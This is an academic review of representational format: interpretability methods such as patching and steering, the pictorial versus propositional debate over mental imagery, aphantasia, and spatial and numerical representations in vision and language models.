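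Topology also discards most of what a dissimilarity matrix contains. In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) suggest a compromise that sets distances below a lower threshold to 0, sets distances above an upper threshold to 1, and keeps a graded scale in between. They reason that very small distances are mostly noise, and that once two patterns are easy to tell apart, moving them further apart makes little difference. In our example, even a single cutoff just above 1 distinguishes the codes. The neighbours of 3 are then 2 and 4 in the magnitude code and 1, 2 and 7 in the binary code, while 3 has no neighbours in the one-hot code.

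### Interventions

Every method so far describes activations without changing them, so none can show whether the network uses what the researcher found. In artificial networks, researchers can test this directly by changing activations during a run and observing the output.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one input and saves the activations at some layer and token position. They then run it on a second input and replace the activations there with the saved ones. If the output changes to match the first run, the patched activations carried information that the network uses. Replacing a whole layer at every position is uninformative because everything after it will repeat the first run, so researchers patch as small a part as they can.

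Patching part of a vector can also test format. Suppose our network uses the binary code, which represents 3 as (0, 1, 1) and 6 as (1, 1, 0). While the network processes 3, we replace the first digit with the first digit of 6 to get (1, 1, 1). If the network then behaves in every way as though the number were 7, its later layers treat that digit as a separate part that can combine with others. The magnitude code has no parts to exchange like this.

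Steering adds a vector to the activations instead:

**h** → **h** + α**v**,

where α sets the strength. A common choice for **v** is the average activation for one group of inputs minus the average for another. For example, we could subtract the vector for 3 from the vector for 4 and add the difference to other numbers. With the magnitude code, this always adds 1. With the binary code the difference is (1, −1, −1), and adding it to 2 gives (1, 0, −1), which is not the code for any number.

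The effect depends on the later layers. If they compute the number with weights of 4, 2 and 1, the result is 3, just as with the magnitude code. If they classify a number as odd when its last digit is above one half, they will classify this one as even, although 3 is odd. An experimenter who looked only at the numerical output would see steering work perfectly and might infer a magnitude code. To identify the format, the experimenter has to test several behaviours that depend on the number in different ways.

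Interventions can also mislead by creating activations that never occur naturally. A long enough steering vector may change the output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. One useful check is to add a random vector of the same length, which should not have the same effect. Another is to keep the changed activations close to natural ones, for instance by moving them along a fitted curve.

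Some studies combine interventions with probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict which internal states from a chain of written reasoning would succeed when patched. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The study also trained control probes on labels shuffled among the states at each position. At the layers it focused on, all 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the probes detected something about the states besides their position.

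## Mental images in the human visual cortex

If you try to remember how many windows your home has, you will probably picture the house and count. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether the representation behind this experience is pictorial or propositional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* warns that "imagery" can mean either the experience or a picture-like representation that may underlie it. Both sides agreed that people have the experience, but at first almost their only evidence about the representation was how long people took to answer questions.

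### Rotation and scanning times

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing depicted ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two objects had the same shape and differed only in orientation, by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was also a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", and 96.8% of their answers were correct.

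For matching pairs, the average response time rose in a nearly straight line, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180, depending on the person. Participants said they imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other. If so, they turned it at roughly 60 degrees per second.

Some of the matching pairs differed by a turn in the plane of the page and others by a turn in depth. Turning a flat picture in its own plane is simple, but turning the object in depth changes the lengths and angles of the lines in the drawing. Yet people took no longer with the turns in depth, so they can't just be rotating a copy of the flat drawing.

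*Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser, 1978) measured how long people take to move their attention across a mental image. Eleven students memorised a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks, redrawing it until every landmark was within 0.64 cm of its true position. The 21 distances between pairs of landmarks were all different. The students then pictured the map, focused on one landmark and heard the name of another. They imagined a black speck flying to it in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. The correlation between distance and average time was 0.97.

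A list of landmarks might produce a similar result if people had to go through more entries to reach more distant landmarks. Kosslyn and colleagues had tested this with letters spaced along a line, and found that times rose with distance even when the number of letters in between was the same. In another experiment, eleven other students heard the same landmark names but only had to decide, as quickly as possible, whether the second landmark was on the map. The correlation between distance and time fell to 0.09. Kosslyn and colleagues inferred that distance matters only when people scan an image, and that images preserve the distances on the map.

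### What people know about seeing

In *Seeing and Visualizing*, Pylyshyn compares such experiments to studying a box that emits short and long pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a certain longer pattern. The box transmits English words in Morse code, so this regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c" rather than from the box's wiring.

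On this view, scanning times are like the pulses. People asked to imagine a speck crossing a map simulate what they would see if one did. They know that longer journeys take longer, so they allow more time for them. They can do this without being aware of that knowledge or trying to please the experimenter. Pylyshyn also asks what colour you see if you imagine a yellow filter overlapping a blue one. Real filters give green, but people who don't know how filters combine colours generally imagine a different colour, one that fits their beliefs.

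Pylyshyn's test is whether an effect is *cognitively penetrable*, meaning that it changes with what people believe or take the task to be, as a fixed property of the mechanism should not. He and Liam Bannon repeated the map experiment with lights at the landmarks. Participants imagined one light going off and another coming on at the same moment, and their response times were unrelated to distance. In another version, participants gave the direction from one landmark to the other as an hour on a clock face. This required them to consult the positions of both landmarks, but distance still had no effect.

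Kosslyn replied that he had claimed only that longer distances take longer when people scan an image, and that nobody had claimed they must always scan. However, people can also choose to imagine a speck that moves fast, moves slowly or stops halfway, so it is unclear what the image itself contributes to the timing. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) later found that people's rates of scanning images were highly correlated with their rates of scanning visible displays. That fits a shared mechanism, but it would also happen if people imitated their usual pace of looking. Scanning times are therefore weak evidence about the format of mental images.

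### Anderson's mimicry argument

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that the problem was more general, and that no behavioural experiment could determine whether mental images are represented as pictures or propositions.

His first premise is that a representation predicts nothing by itself. A theory also needs a process *E* that encodes a stimulus *S* as an internal state, a process *T* that transforms one state into another, and a process *D* that turns a state into a response. Experimenters observe only the stimuli, the responses and the time between them.

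The second premise is that the rival theory preserves the same distinctions. Every pictorial state *I* has a propositional description *f*(*I*), different pictures get different descriptions, and we can compute the translation in both directions. Anderson assumes that propositions can describe everything in a picture. For a picture made of dots, we could list the colour and brightness of each dot.

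We can now construct a propositional theory from the pictorial one:

*E*\*(*S*) = *f*(*E*(*S*)),  *T*\* = *f* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*<sup>−1</sup>,  *D*\* = *D* ∘ *f*<sup>−1</sup>.

Reading from right to left, *T*\* translates a description into a picture, transforms the picture as the original theory does, and translates the result back. If *T* turns *I*<sub>1</sub> into *I*<sub>2</sub>, then *T*\* turns *f*(*I*<sub>1</sub>) into *f*(*I*<sub>2</sub>). At the end,

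*D*\*(*f*(*I*<sub>2</sub>)) = *D*(*f*<sup>−1</sup>(*f*(*I*<sub>2</sub>))) = *D*(*I*<sub>2</sub>),

so the two theories predict the same response to every stimulus.

To match response times as well, Anderson must assume that the propositional system is fast enough to do the translations and still finish each step at the same time as the pictorial one. He thought too little was known about the brain's hardware to rule this out.

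The propositional theory that keeps converting its propositions into pictures is only meant to prove that a matching theory exists, and there may be a simpler one. Anderson's example is the rotation of a letter R. In the pictorial model, a grid of ones and zeros turns in small steps until the letter is upright, and is then compared with a stored grid. The propositional model lists the letter's six line segments, with their lengths, the angles between them and their orientation. It rotates the letter without a grid, by changing the orientation a small amount at each step. In both models, response times rise linearly with the angle of rotation.

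Both the propositional and the pictorial model could change the orientation by 180 degrees in one step, so this possibility is not an objection to the propositional model in particular. A computer can calculate where each dot of a grid would land after a half turn as easily as after a turn of one degree. In both models, the small steps are an additional assumption about the process.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. He rejected the assumption that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories. He also denied that a propositional model is as credible as an image model merely because it can explain the same data. In his view, differences in representation can affect performance qualitatively.

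Pylyshyn also rejected Anderson's conclusion, although he opposed the pictorial theory. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he considered "relative complexity evidence" the main way to test computational theories. This is evidence about how much more work one input takes than another. Translating a grid into a list of lines, for example, should take longer for a figure with twenty lines than for one with six. A system that relied on this translation could take the same time for both only by working faster on the more complicated figure, and we would need independent reason to believe that it did. Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

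The proof is sound, but it depends heavily on the premise about speed. If formats differ in which operations they make easy, a theorist who is free to set the speed of every operation can cancel the difference. Anderson accepted part of this. He thought that efficiency and simplicity might show whether people have one code or several, but not whether any of the codes is pictorial. He also had some sympathy for the view that the distinction becomes almost meaningless once the operations in two systems correspond exactly.

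Anderson made one exception, for "decisive physiological data". If we opened the brain and found a grid of data on its surface that formed a picture of the imagined object, he thought that would have to count as evidence, though he considered finding one unlikely.

### Maps at the back of the brain

The visual cortex does contain something like Anderson's grid. Several of its areas are *retinotopic*, meaning that neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. In the primary visual cortex, V1, each hemisphere has a map of the opposite half of the field.

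These maps are heavily distorted. A standard estimate for human V1 gives the distance across the cortex, in millimetres, from the point representing the centre of gaze to the point representing an angle of *e* degrees away from it:

*x* = 17.3 ln(1 + *e*/0.75).

The first 5 degrees take up about 35 mm and the next 5 only about 11 mm.

Brain scans suggested that people use the visual cortex when they imagine things. Kosslyn and colleagues (1994) had people do the same task with mental images of large and small objects. Activity in the medial occipital cortex, which includes V1, was in different places for the two sizes. Using the same task for both sizes avoided comparing tasks that might differ in other ways.

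Activity alone doesn't show that the area contributes anything. In 1999, Kosslyn's group combined scanning with magnetic stimulation, which temporarily disrupts the cortex beneath the coil. With their eyes closed, participants visualised sets of stripes and compared properties such as their lengths. V1 was active during this task. Participants performed worse after repeated magnetic pulses to the medial occipital cortex than after sham stimulation, both when they visualised the stripes and when they could see them. This is good evidence that the region plays a part in the task, though magnetic pulses are far too coarse to show what the arrangement of its cells contributes.

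Decoding gives more detail about what the activity represents. In 2015, Thomas Naselaris and colleagues scanned people while they looked at photographs. For each small volume of visual cortex, the researchers fitted a model that predicted its activity from simple features of the photograph, such as the positions and orientations of edges. They then scanned the same people imagining works of art they had memorised. Using the models fitted to seen photographs, the researchers could pick out the imagined work from thousands of randomly chosen images. They did better using parts of the cortex more strongly tuned to simple visual features.

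These models include position, so their success suggests that different parts of the activity represent different parts of the imagined scene, as a pictorial format requires. The models were fitted to activity during seeing and then applied to imagining without being refitted. This is a harder test than prediction alone, which can be misleading, as it was when Popov and colleagues predicted binary digits from decimal ones.

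Other evidence counts against a role for early visual cortex in imagery. In 2021, Alfredo Spagna and colleagues combined the results of 46 brain-scanning studies, 27 of them on visual imagery. They found consistent activity in frontal and parietal areas and in part of the left fusiform gyrus, a later visual area, but no evidence of imagery-related activity in early visual cortex. Patients whose damage is confined to the occipital cortex also often report vivid imagery. The conflict may be partly due to method, since a pattern of activity can carry information without raising the overall level of activity. The patients' reports are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that people can imagine things without the early visual maps.

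### Literal and functional space

There are two claims one could make when calling a mental image spatial, and the debate has often merged them.

One sense in which a mental image could be like a picture is that its parts are laid out in space on the surface of the brain. Representational similarity analysis cannot detect this layout because it does not measure where cells lie. If we could move the neurons of V1 to random places while preserving every connection and the time signals take to travel along it, the map would be gone but the computation would not change.

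The other claim is that the image occupies a *functional space*, defined by the operations available to the system. For example, activity might pass directly between cells representing neighbouring points but have to go through intermediate cells to reach those representing distant ones. This could be true wherever the cells are physically located.

Kosslyn's early computer model represented an image as a matrix, a table of cells identified by row and column. Pylyshyn objects that cells (25, 43) and (25, 44) are adjacent only in the way we think about the table. In the computer they are two separate registers, and it can fetch the contents of any cell without passing through others. The model scans cell by cell only if someone adds a rule to make it do so, and we could add the same rule to a list of sentences. On a physical surface, by contrast, the time it takes to cover a distance at a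 given speed follows from the laws of nature. Pylyshyn concludes that a "functional space" like the matrix explains nothing, because it has whatever properties the theorist gives it.

He is right about a matrix in an ordinary computer, but a brain has fixed connections, and these can limit how activity spreads whether or not a theorist needs them to. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's outer constraints are limits of this kind. A claim about functional space can therefore be tested as a claim about wiring. Scanning times are a poor test because people can jump from one landmark to another when the task prompts them to.

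The claim that mental images occupy literal space in the cortex faces more difficulties. Pylyshyn argues that mental images are neither two-dimensional nor retinotopic, because we can rotate objects in depth as quickly as in the plane and can imagine the room behind us. V1's distortion of the visual field also makes the scanning experiments harder to explain. If attention crossed the cortex at a constant speed, moving from the centre of gaze to 5 degrees away would take more than three times as long as moving from 5 to 10 degrees. But the times in the island experiment rose steadily with distance on the map. The image might instead slide past a fixed point of focus, but then the speed of the sliding would need its own explanation.

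Kosslyn replies that the maps are one part of a larger system, in which parietal areas represent locations and help to supply the third dimension. He does not think of an image as a picture that someone inspects. He calls a pictorial format "depictive" and requires that distances between parts of the representation preserve distances on the object. He maintains that the visual maps literally meet this requirement, and he cites the effects of stimulation and damage as evidence that imagery depends on them. In 2015, he and Joel Pearson argued that the evidence had settled the original question by showing that people use at least one depictive format and do not always rely on propositions. They argued that research should now investigate what other formats there are.

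The decoding and stimulation results support a pictorial format in the functional sense, at least for some tasks, but they don't show that any later process depends on distances across the tissue. As Artiga suggested, the orderly layout may be only a side effect of how the brain saves energy.

### People without mental images

In 2015, the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues introduced the term *aphantasia* for the absence of voluntary visual imagery. People with aphantasia may know exactly what their kitchen looks like but report that they cannot picture it. By studying them, researchers can test how far the classic results depend on the experience of imagery.

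Lachlan Kay, Rebecca Keogh and Pearson reported in 2024 on a large group of people with aphantasia who had done mental rotation tasks, including one with three-dimensional block figures. They were slower but more accurate than other participants, and their response times increased with angle in the usual straight line. They also tended to describe more analytic strategies, whereas the others more often said they rotated the whole object. The pattern that Shepard and Metzler's participants explained by imagined rotation therefore also occurs in people who report no images. This is close to what Anderson predicted, although the two groups differed in speed and accuracy.

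People with aphantasia may have pictorial representations without experiencing them. A brain-scanning study published in 2025 by Shuai Chang, Pearson, Ming Meng and colleagues gives this idea some support but also complicates it. They asked people with and without aphantasia to imagine visual patterns, and could decode the content from V1 equally well in both groups. In people with ordinary imagery, this activity was similar enough to activity during seeing for a decoder to transfer between the two, but this was not the case in people with aphantasia. Their informative activity was also in the hemisphere on the same side as the imagined pattern, whereas V1 represents a seen pattern in the opposite hemisphere.

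In people with aphantasia, V1 thus seems to carry information about what they are trying to imagine, but not in the form it takes when they see. This information may be a weaker or altered sensory representation, or something more abstract. A decoder trained and tested only on their attempts to imagine would have recovered the content without revealing that difference in form.

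## Pictures and imagery tasks in vision and language models

In 1989, Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah introduced a task in which people imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to its bottom centre. The result should look like an umbrella. Many psychologists thought people could solve the task only with mental images. Since the instructions and the answers are both in words, we can also give it to a language model.

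McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, did this with 60 items. Twelve came from the 1989 study, and they wrote the other 48 so that models could not have learned the answers in training. One new item builds a computer mouse from an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D. A hundred people each listened to recordings of 15 items and named what they had imagined, without drawing anything. The models read the instructions as text.

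Each item could have several reasonable answers, since one figure might look like balloons, a bunch of flowers or an ice cream. McCarty and Morales therefore drew the figure for each item and asked 376 other people to rate how well it represented each answer, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These raters gave high marks to overly literal answers, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d, so McCarty and Morales also rated every answer themselves. The final score is the average of the raters' mean rating and McCarty and Morales's own rating.

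| | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), high reasoning | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro (OpenAI) | 3.31 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3.13 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 2.97 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, also generating images | 2.77 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 2.53 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL (open model, trained on text and images) | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 (open model, trained on text) | 1.58 |

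Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro scored significantly higher than people. McCarty and Morales report that o3 did too, but its *p*-value of 0.0067 is above the threshold of 0.0028 that they set to correct for 18 comparisons. With minimal reasoning (the text a model writes for itself before answering), GPT-5's score fell from 3.35 to 2.04. When o3 had to generate and use an image at each step, its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77.

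McCarty and Morales (2026) report in *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models* that people and models often failed on different items. In one type of error, a balloon with a string and a bow becomes a stick person because the parts have the wrong proportions. Errors like this could be useful evidence about format, since a picture has to give the bow some size but a description can omit it. Researchers would first have to sort the errors of people and models by whether an incomplete description could have caused them.

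### Three explanations for the scores

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations. A model might reason with propositions learned from text alone, such as descriptions of the shapes of letters. It might reason with propositions but also draw on visual knowledge from its training images. Or it might form something like a picture and transform it. McCarty and Morales favour a propositional explanation, because the models work in language tokens and do better when they produce more of them.

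But the people in the experiment also heard words and answered in words, and this doesn't tell us the format of what they imagined. Between its input and output tokens, a transformer computes with continuous vectors, which can have any of the formats discussed so far. Anderson's mimicry argument also applies here, since a suitable propositional system could give the same answers as any pictorial one. We would have to examine activations to tell which kind of system a model uses, and the companies behind the best-scoring models do not release those. Outsiders also can't compare versions of these models trained with and without images.

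The effect of reasoning is better evidence. A model can list the position of each stroke in a letter, then update the list after a rotation, and this written part is propositional. However, writing more text also gives the model more computation, and we can't tell from the scores what format its activations have while it writes.

The drop with generated images is weak evidence against internal pictures, because o3 used a separate image generator, and such generators often make mistakes when they combine parts. Models are also poor at using pictures, as Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) found with *MentisOculi*, a set of visual puzzles. Models that drew intermediate steps generally did worse than their text-only counterparts, and on most of the puzzles they didn't make good use of even correct drawings. In one puzzle, the player frees a red car from a crowded car park by moving the vehicles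 in its way. When Zeller and colleagues replaced the picture with a list of each vehicle's coordinates, size and orientation, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did as well as people who saw the picture. For people, the list makes the puzzle far harder. Models and people therefore differ in which operations are easy for them, which bears on the format of their representations, although the experiment changed the format of the input.

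Open models let us compare training with and without images. The difference between Qwen 3 and Qwen 3 VL on the letter task was not significant (*p* = 0.109), and both scored too low for the comparison to be very informative. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, used an easier task. The model reads a description of someone turning left or right in a room and seeing an object after each turn, then has to name the object in view after the last turn. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-VL-32B got 96.6% right and its text-only counterpart 58.0%. This suggests that visual training can help with a purely verbal task. However, the text-only Qwen2.5-32B beat the version trained on images by 72.8% to 59.8%, although Yang and colleagues call the advantage of visual training consistent.

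They also trained linear probes on two models that answered without reasoning. In most layers, the probes decoded the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy, but they were much less accurate at decoding which way the person now faced. A model that kept an up-to-date picture of the room should represent the person's current orientation at least as clearly as the last instruction.

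### Newer models and rotated images

There don't seem to be any published scores on the letter task for models newer than Gemini 3 Pro. The closest results come from puzzles that show the model an image. In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) tested three leading models from 2026 on rotated geometric figures. GPT-5.6 Sol got 84.8% right, Claude Opus 5 got 76.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55.1%. People got 93.3%, and 17 other, mostly older models averaged 25.8%, which is about chance. On puzzles about three-dimensional shapes, the three leading models scored between 24% and 45%, compared with 85% for people.

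The uneven progress makes a general ability to rotate images unlikely. When the figures were everyday objects instead of geometric shapes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 35.1%, while the other two models scored 74.2% and 80.4%.

Some models do much better if they can rotate the image. On the everyday objects, o3's score rose from 40.2% to 91.8% when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues let it run code that could crop and turn images. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with pairs of letters, one rotated and possibly mirrored. Without tools, models made more errors at the angles where people took longer (*r* = −0.88 between human response time and model accuracy, for angles up to 90 degrees). With tools, o3 was nearly perfect. Its difficulty was therefore in rotating the letter without an external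 image, rather than in identifying that the letter had to be rotated.

### The grid of image patches

A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, and a language model that reads them along with the text. The encoder is usually a vision transformer, which cuts the image into a grid of square patches and gives each patch its own vector. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels makes a grid of 14 by 14 patches if each patch is 16 pixels wide. In the standard design, the vector for row *r* and column *c* starts as

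**x**<sub>*rc*</sub> = *W***p**<sub>*rc*</sub> + **e**<sub>*rc*</sub>,

where **p**<sub>*rc*</sub> lists the patch's pixel values, *W* is a learned matrix, and **e**<sub>*rc*</sub> is a learned vector for that place in the grid.

This input satisfies the Picture Principle by design. Each vector stands for a patch of the image, and any group of vectors stands for the region its patches cover. The spatial relations depend on the position vectors **e**<sub>*rc*</sub>, because attention compares patches by their contents, wherever they are stored. Without the position vectors, shuffling the patches would not change any patch's output vector.

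After the first attention layer, any patch's vector can contain information from the whole image, so we would need two kinds of evidence to conclude that a later layer is still pictorial. First, replacing the vectors for one region should change only what the model reports about that region, which would show that the layer keeps the layout. Second, moving an object's vectors to another part of the grid should make the model report the object there, which would show that later processing uses the layout. If the model still reports the old location, the location is part of each vector's content, and later processing doesn't use the arrangement of the vectors.

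Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, did the replacement experiment on three open models. They used scatter plots in which coloured shapes marked points on an 8 by 8 grid. They copied the vectors for the patches containing the points in one plot into the same positions for another plot. Before the first layer, this always changed the answer to the one for the first plot, because it amounts to swapping the images. In deeper layers it worked less often, while the remaining patches stayed about as important or became more so. The encoders therefore keep the layout only partly. The experiment doesn't test whether later layers use the layout, because every vector kept its original position.

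### Coordinates in the encoder and the language model

Tartaglini and colleagues also asked the models to list the coordinates of every point. LLaMA-3.2 was 91% accurate on the simplest plots but only 20% on plots with many points. LLaVA-OneVision fell from a peak of 60% to 20%, while InternVL3 remained nearly perfect. Yet linear probes recovered the positions from all three vision encoders with 100% accuracy, even when the model's answer was wrong. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the errors arise in the transfer from the encoder to the language model.

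The probes succeeded on combinations of horizontal and vertical position that were missing from their training data. If the encoder represented a point's location only by which patch contained it, they should have failed, just as a probe on the one-hot code fails for a number missing from its training data. Their success suggests that the vectors also represent horizontal and vertical position separately, more like a pair of magnitudes than a mark on a picture.

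McCarty and Morales cite this study as evidence that pictorial information disappears early in the language model. But probe accuracy fell sharply and stayed low only in LLaVA-OneVision. It rose through the language layers of LLaMA-3.2 and remained fairly high in InternVL3. Also, the probes tested for coordinates, which need not be encoded pictorially.

Another result does suggest that the models can use something other than a list. When Tartaglini and colleagues supplied the correct coordinates in writing, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision got much better at tasks such as calculating the distance between two points. But on plots of 16 to 128 points, the written coordinates made all three models worse at judging correlations, clusters and outliers. Overall patterns are hard to find in a list, although distances are easy to calculate from one. The models may therefore have been judging the patterns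 from visual information, and the written coordinates may have displaced that information or distracted the models from it.

### Rotation in vision transformers

Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, tested vision transformers with block figures like those of Shepard and Metzler, as well as rotated text and photorealistic scenes of fruit on a table. For each kind of stimulus they made 20,000 pairs of images, half showing the same thing from two viewpoints and half including a mirrored version. They averaged each image's patch vectors at a given layer into one vector, then trained a small non-linear classifier to decide whether each pair matched.

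The models differed mainly in their training. Google's ViT learned to assign images to labelled categories, CLIP learned to match images to captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without labels to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. ViT generally did worst, perhaps because an object's category doesn't depend on its orientation, so learning categories encourages a network to discard orientation. Most models did best in their middle layers. On the hardest block figures, which could differ by any rotation, only the largest DINOv3 model succeeded, at around layer 18.

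Mason and colleagues attribute the advantage to self-supervised training, which needs no labels. But they also tested a self-supervised model that learns by filling in hidden patches, and it failed in every layer. Training without labels is therefore not enough to explain the difference.

One block figure was rotated through a full circle, and the DINO models' activations were plotted on their first two principal components. The points from layer 16 formed a smooth ring in order of angle, but those from layer 3 did not. The images already form a closed loop, since a small turn changes the pixels a little and a full turn restores them, but in layer 16 rotation accounts for most of the variance. A ring like this is consistent with an analogue format for orientation.

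The vision transformers did not perform a mental rotation, because they processed each image separately and the added classifier made the comparison. The classifier's results are also not evidence of a picture, because averaging the patches discards their layout before the classifier receives them. Accuracy fell as the angle grew, which Mason and colleagues compare to people's longer response times. But larger turns also make the two images less alike, which could make any comparison harder.

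### Eyes in drawings and in prose

Language models can also draw and interpret pictures made of text. ASCII art arranges typed characters into a figure, and SVG code specifies shapes by their coordinates, sizes and colours. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary experiments on how Claude models represent such drawings. The experiments used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into a sum of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to eyes in ASCII faces, to circles representing eyes in SVG code, and to descriptions of eyes in several languages.

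This is better evidence that the feature represents a concept than that it represents a picture. An @ sign, a line of code specifying a circle and the word "eye" can all stand for an eye, but their shapes have little in common. The feature also has no parts that stand for parts of an eye, and its activation alone doesn't specify where the eye is.

There might still be a picture elsewhere in the activations, because the feature depends on the rest of the drawing. An @ sign activated it only after lines that established a face, and a circle in SVG code activated it only after the circle for the head. When the researchers moved the code for the eyes before the code for the head, the activation disappeared. This doesn't rule out a picture, because a language model processes text from left to right, so there was no face yet to put the eyes in.

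A more direct test would change only the coordinates. If we moved the circle for an eye to an empty corner of the drawing but left its line of code in place, a model whose representation has a spatial layout should no longer represent the circle as an eye. In a related experiment, Anthropic researchers moved the code for the mouth away from the eyes in a drawing of a dog, and a mouth feature then responded most strongly to the dog's red collar. They could not tell whether this was because the collar was near the eyes in the code, near them in the drawing, or shaped like a mouth.

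The researchers also steered the model while it drew a smiley face. Pushing against a feature that promotes the word "smile" produced a frown, and a weaker push produced a straight mouth. Strengthening a "cat" feature added ears and whiskers. These features affect what the model draws, but an instruction to draw a cat would also add whiskers. Anthropic leaves open whether the model pictures an image before drawing it.

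### Models trained to imagine

Some researchers have tried to give vision-language models something like mental images. At certain points in its reasoning, the model produces vectors instead of words and uses them as input for its next steps. Training makes these "latent tokens" more similar to the vectors an image encoder produces from a helpful picture, often an enlarged part of the original image.

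Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four of these models by removing the latent tokens or replacing them with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated image. For every model on two visual benchmarks, at least one of these changes left accuracy within two percentage points of normal. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, found that latent tokens were nearly the same even for very different images. They got better results by training a model to describe the helpful pictures in words.

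Viveiros and colleagues suspected that the models ignored the latent tokens because an enlarged part of an image adds no new information. They therefore trained a model on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, where the latent tokens came from a picture showing the rotation. The model answered 86% of the puzzles correctly when given the correct latent tokens, but 33% when it produced the tokens itself. Guessing would give 25%. The model had learned to use information about a rotated shape but not to produce it.

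### A model that rotates a spatial representation

Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, built a network in which rotation is an explicit step. An encoder turns an image of a block figure into activations on a three-dimensional grid. To rotate the figure, the network moves the activations around the grid:

**z**′(**q**) = **z**(*R*<sup>−1</sup>**q**).

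Here **z**(**q**) is the activation at grid position **q**, and *R* is the rotation. Positions between grid points get values interpolated from their neighbours. A second module translates the grid into a list of directions from one cube to the next, such as "up" or "left". A third compares the lists for the two figures. It either outputs "same" or "mirror image", or rotates one of the grids by 90 or 180 degrees and tries again.

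They chose these large steps after a virtual reality experiment in which people could turn one of the figures with a thumbstick. People made 1.05 turns on average and usually stopped with the figures within 45 degrees of each other. The model made a similar number of turns and got 96.1% of pairs right on figures it had not seen in training. It also partly reproduces the rise in human response times with angle, because figures further apart more often need a turn. But it needs about one turn at both 120 and 180 degrees, so it doesn't account for people being slower at 180.

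Later processing uses the layout of this grid, unlike that of the ring that Mason and colleagues found. The rotation works only because neighbouring positions in the grid stand for neighbouring places in the figure. But Khazoum and colleagues wrote the rotation step themselves, so their model shows that a network can work this way but doesn't show that one would learn to.

They also say they are unsure whether the task fully needs the three-dimensional grid, since the rotation could have acted on the lists of directions. When they removed the grid and trained the second module directly on images, it failed to learn the lists. But when they kept the grid and retrained the last module to answer from the two lists without rotating anything, accuracy was 97.0%, slightly higher than with rotation.

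## Numbers in language models

Researchers have found integers arranged in the activations of language models along a logarithmic line, on a linear scale, on a circle for each decimal digit, on a helix, and as a mixture of waves. These arrangements could be parts of one code rather than different formats, because one code can contain several patterns and each method can detect only some of them. For example, the binary code for 0 to 7 also correlated with magnitude.

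### The number line

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for a single line in activation space that represents numbers. They used prompts like "7=7, 1012=1012, 95=95, 9987=", which lead a model to repeat the last number, and recorded the activations at the final equals sign. The numbers came from groups around 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, plus the numbers from 1 to 20. They used PCA to find each number's position on the first principal component.

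If position were proportional to the number, each step from one group to the next would be ten times as long as the step before, whereas on a logarithmic scale all the steps would be equally long. AlQuabeh and colleagues fitted the length of step *i* as αβ<sup>*i*</sup>, so β is 10 for a linear scale and 1 for a logarithmic one. In six models, β ranged from 0.54 (Pythia-2.8B) to 1.33 (Llama 3.2 1B). The rank correlation between the order of the points and the order of the numbers was above 0.9 in five of the models, but only 0.41 in Llama 3.1 8B.

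The experiment was repeated with random strings of letters, which have a length but no numerical value. In Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, the strings also lined up well (0.89). Since the logarithm of a number is roughly its number of digits, the line formed by numbers in these two models may partly reflect their length.

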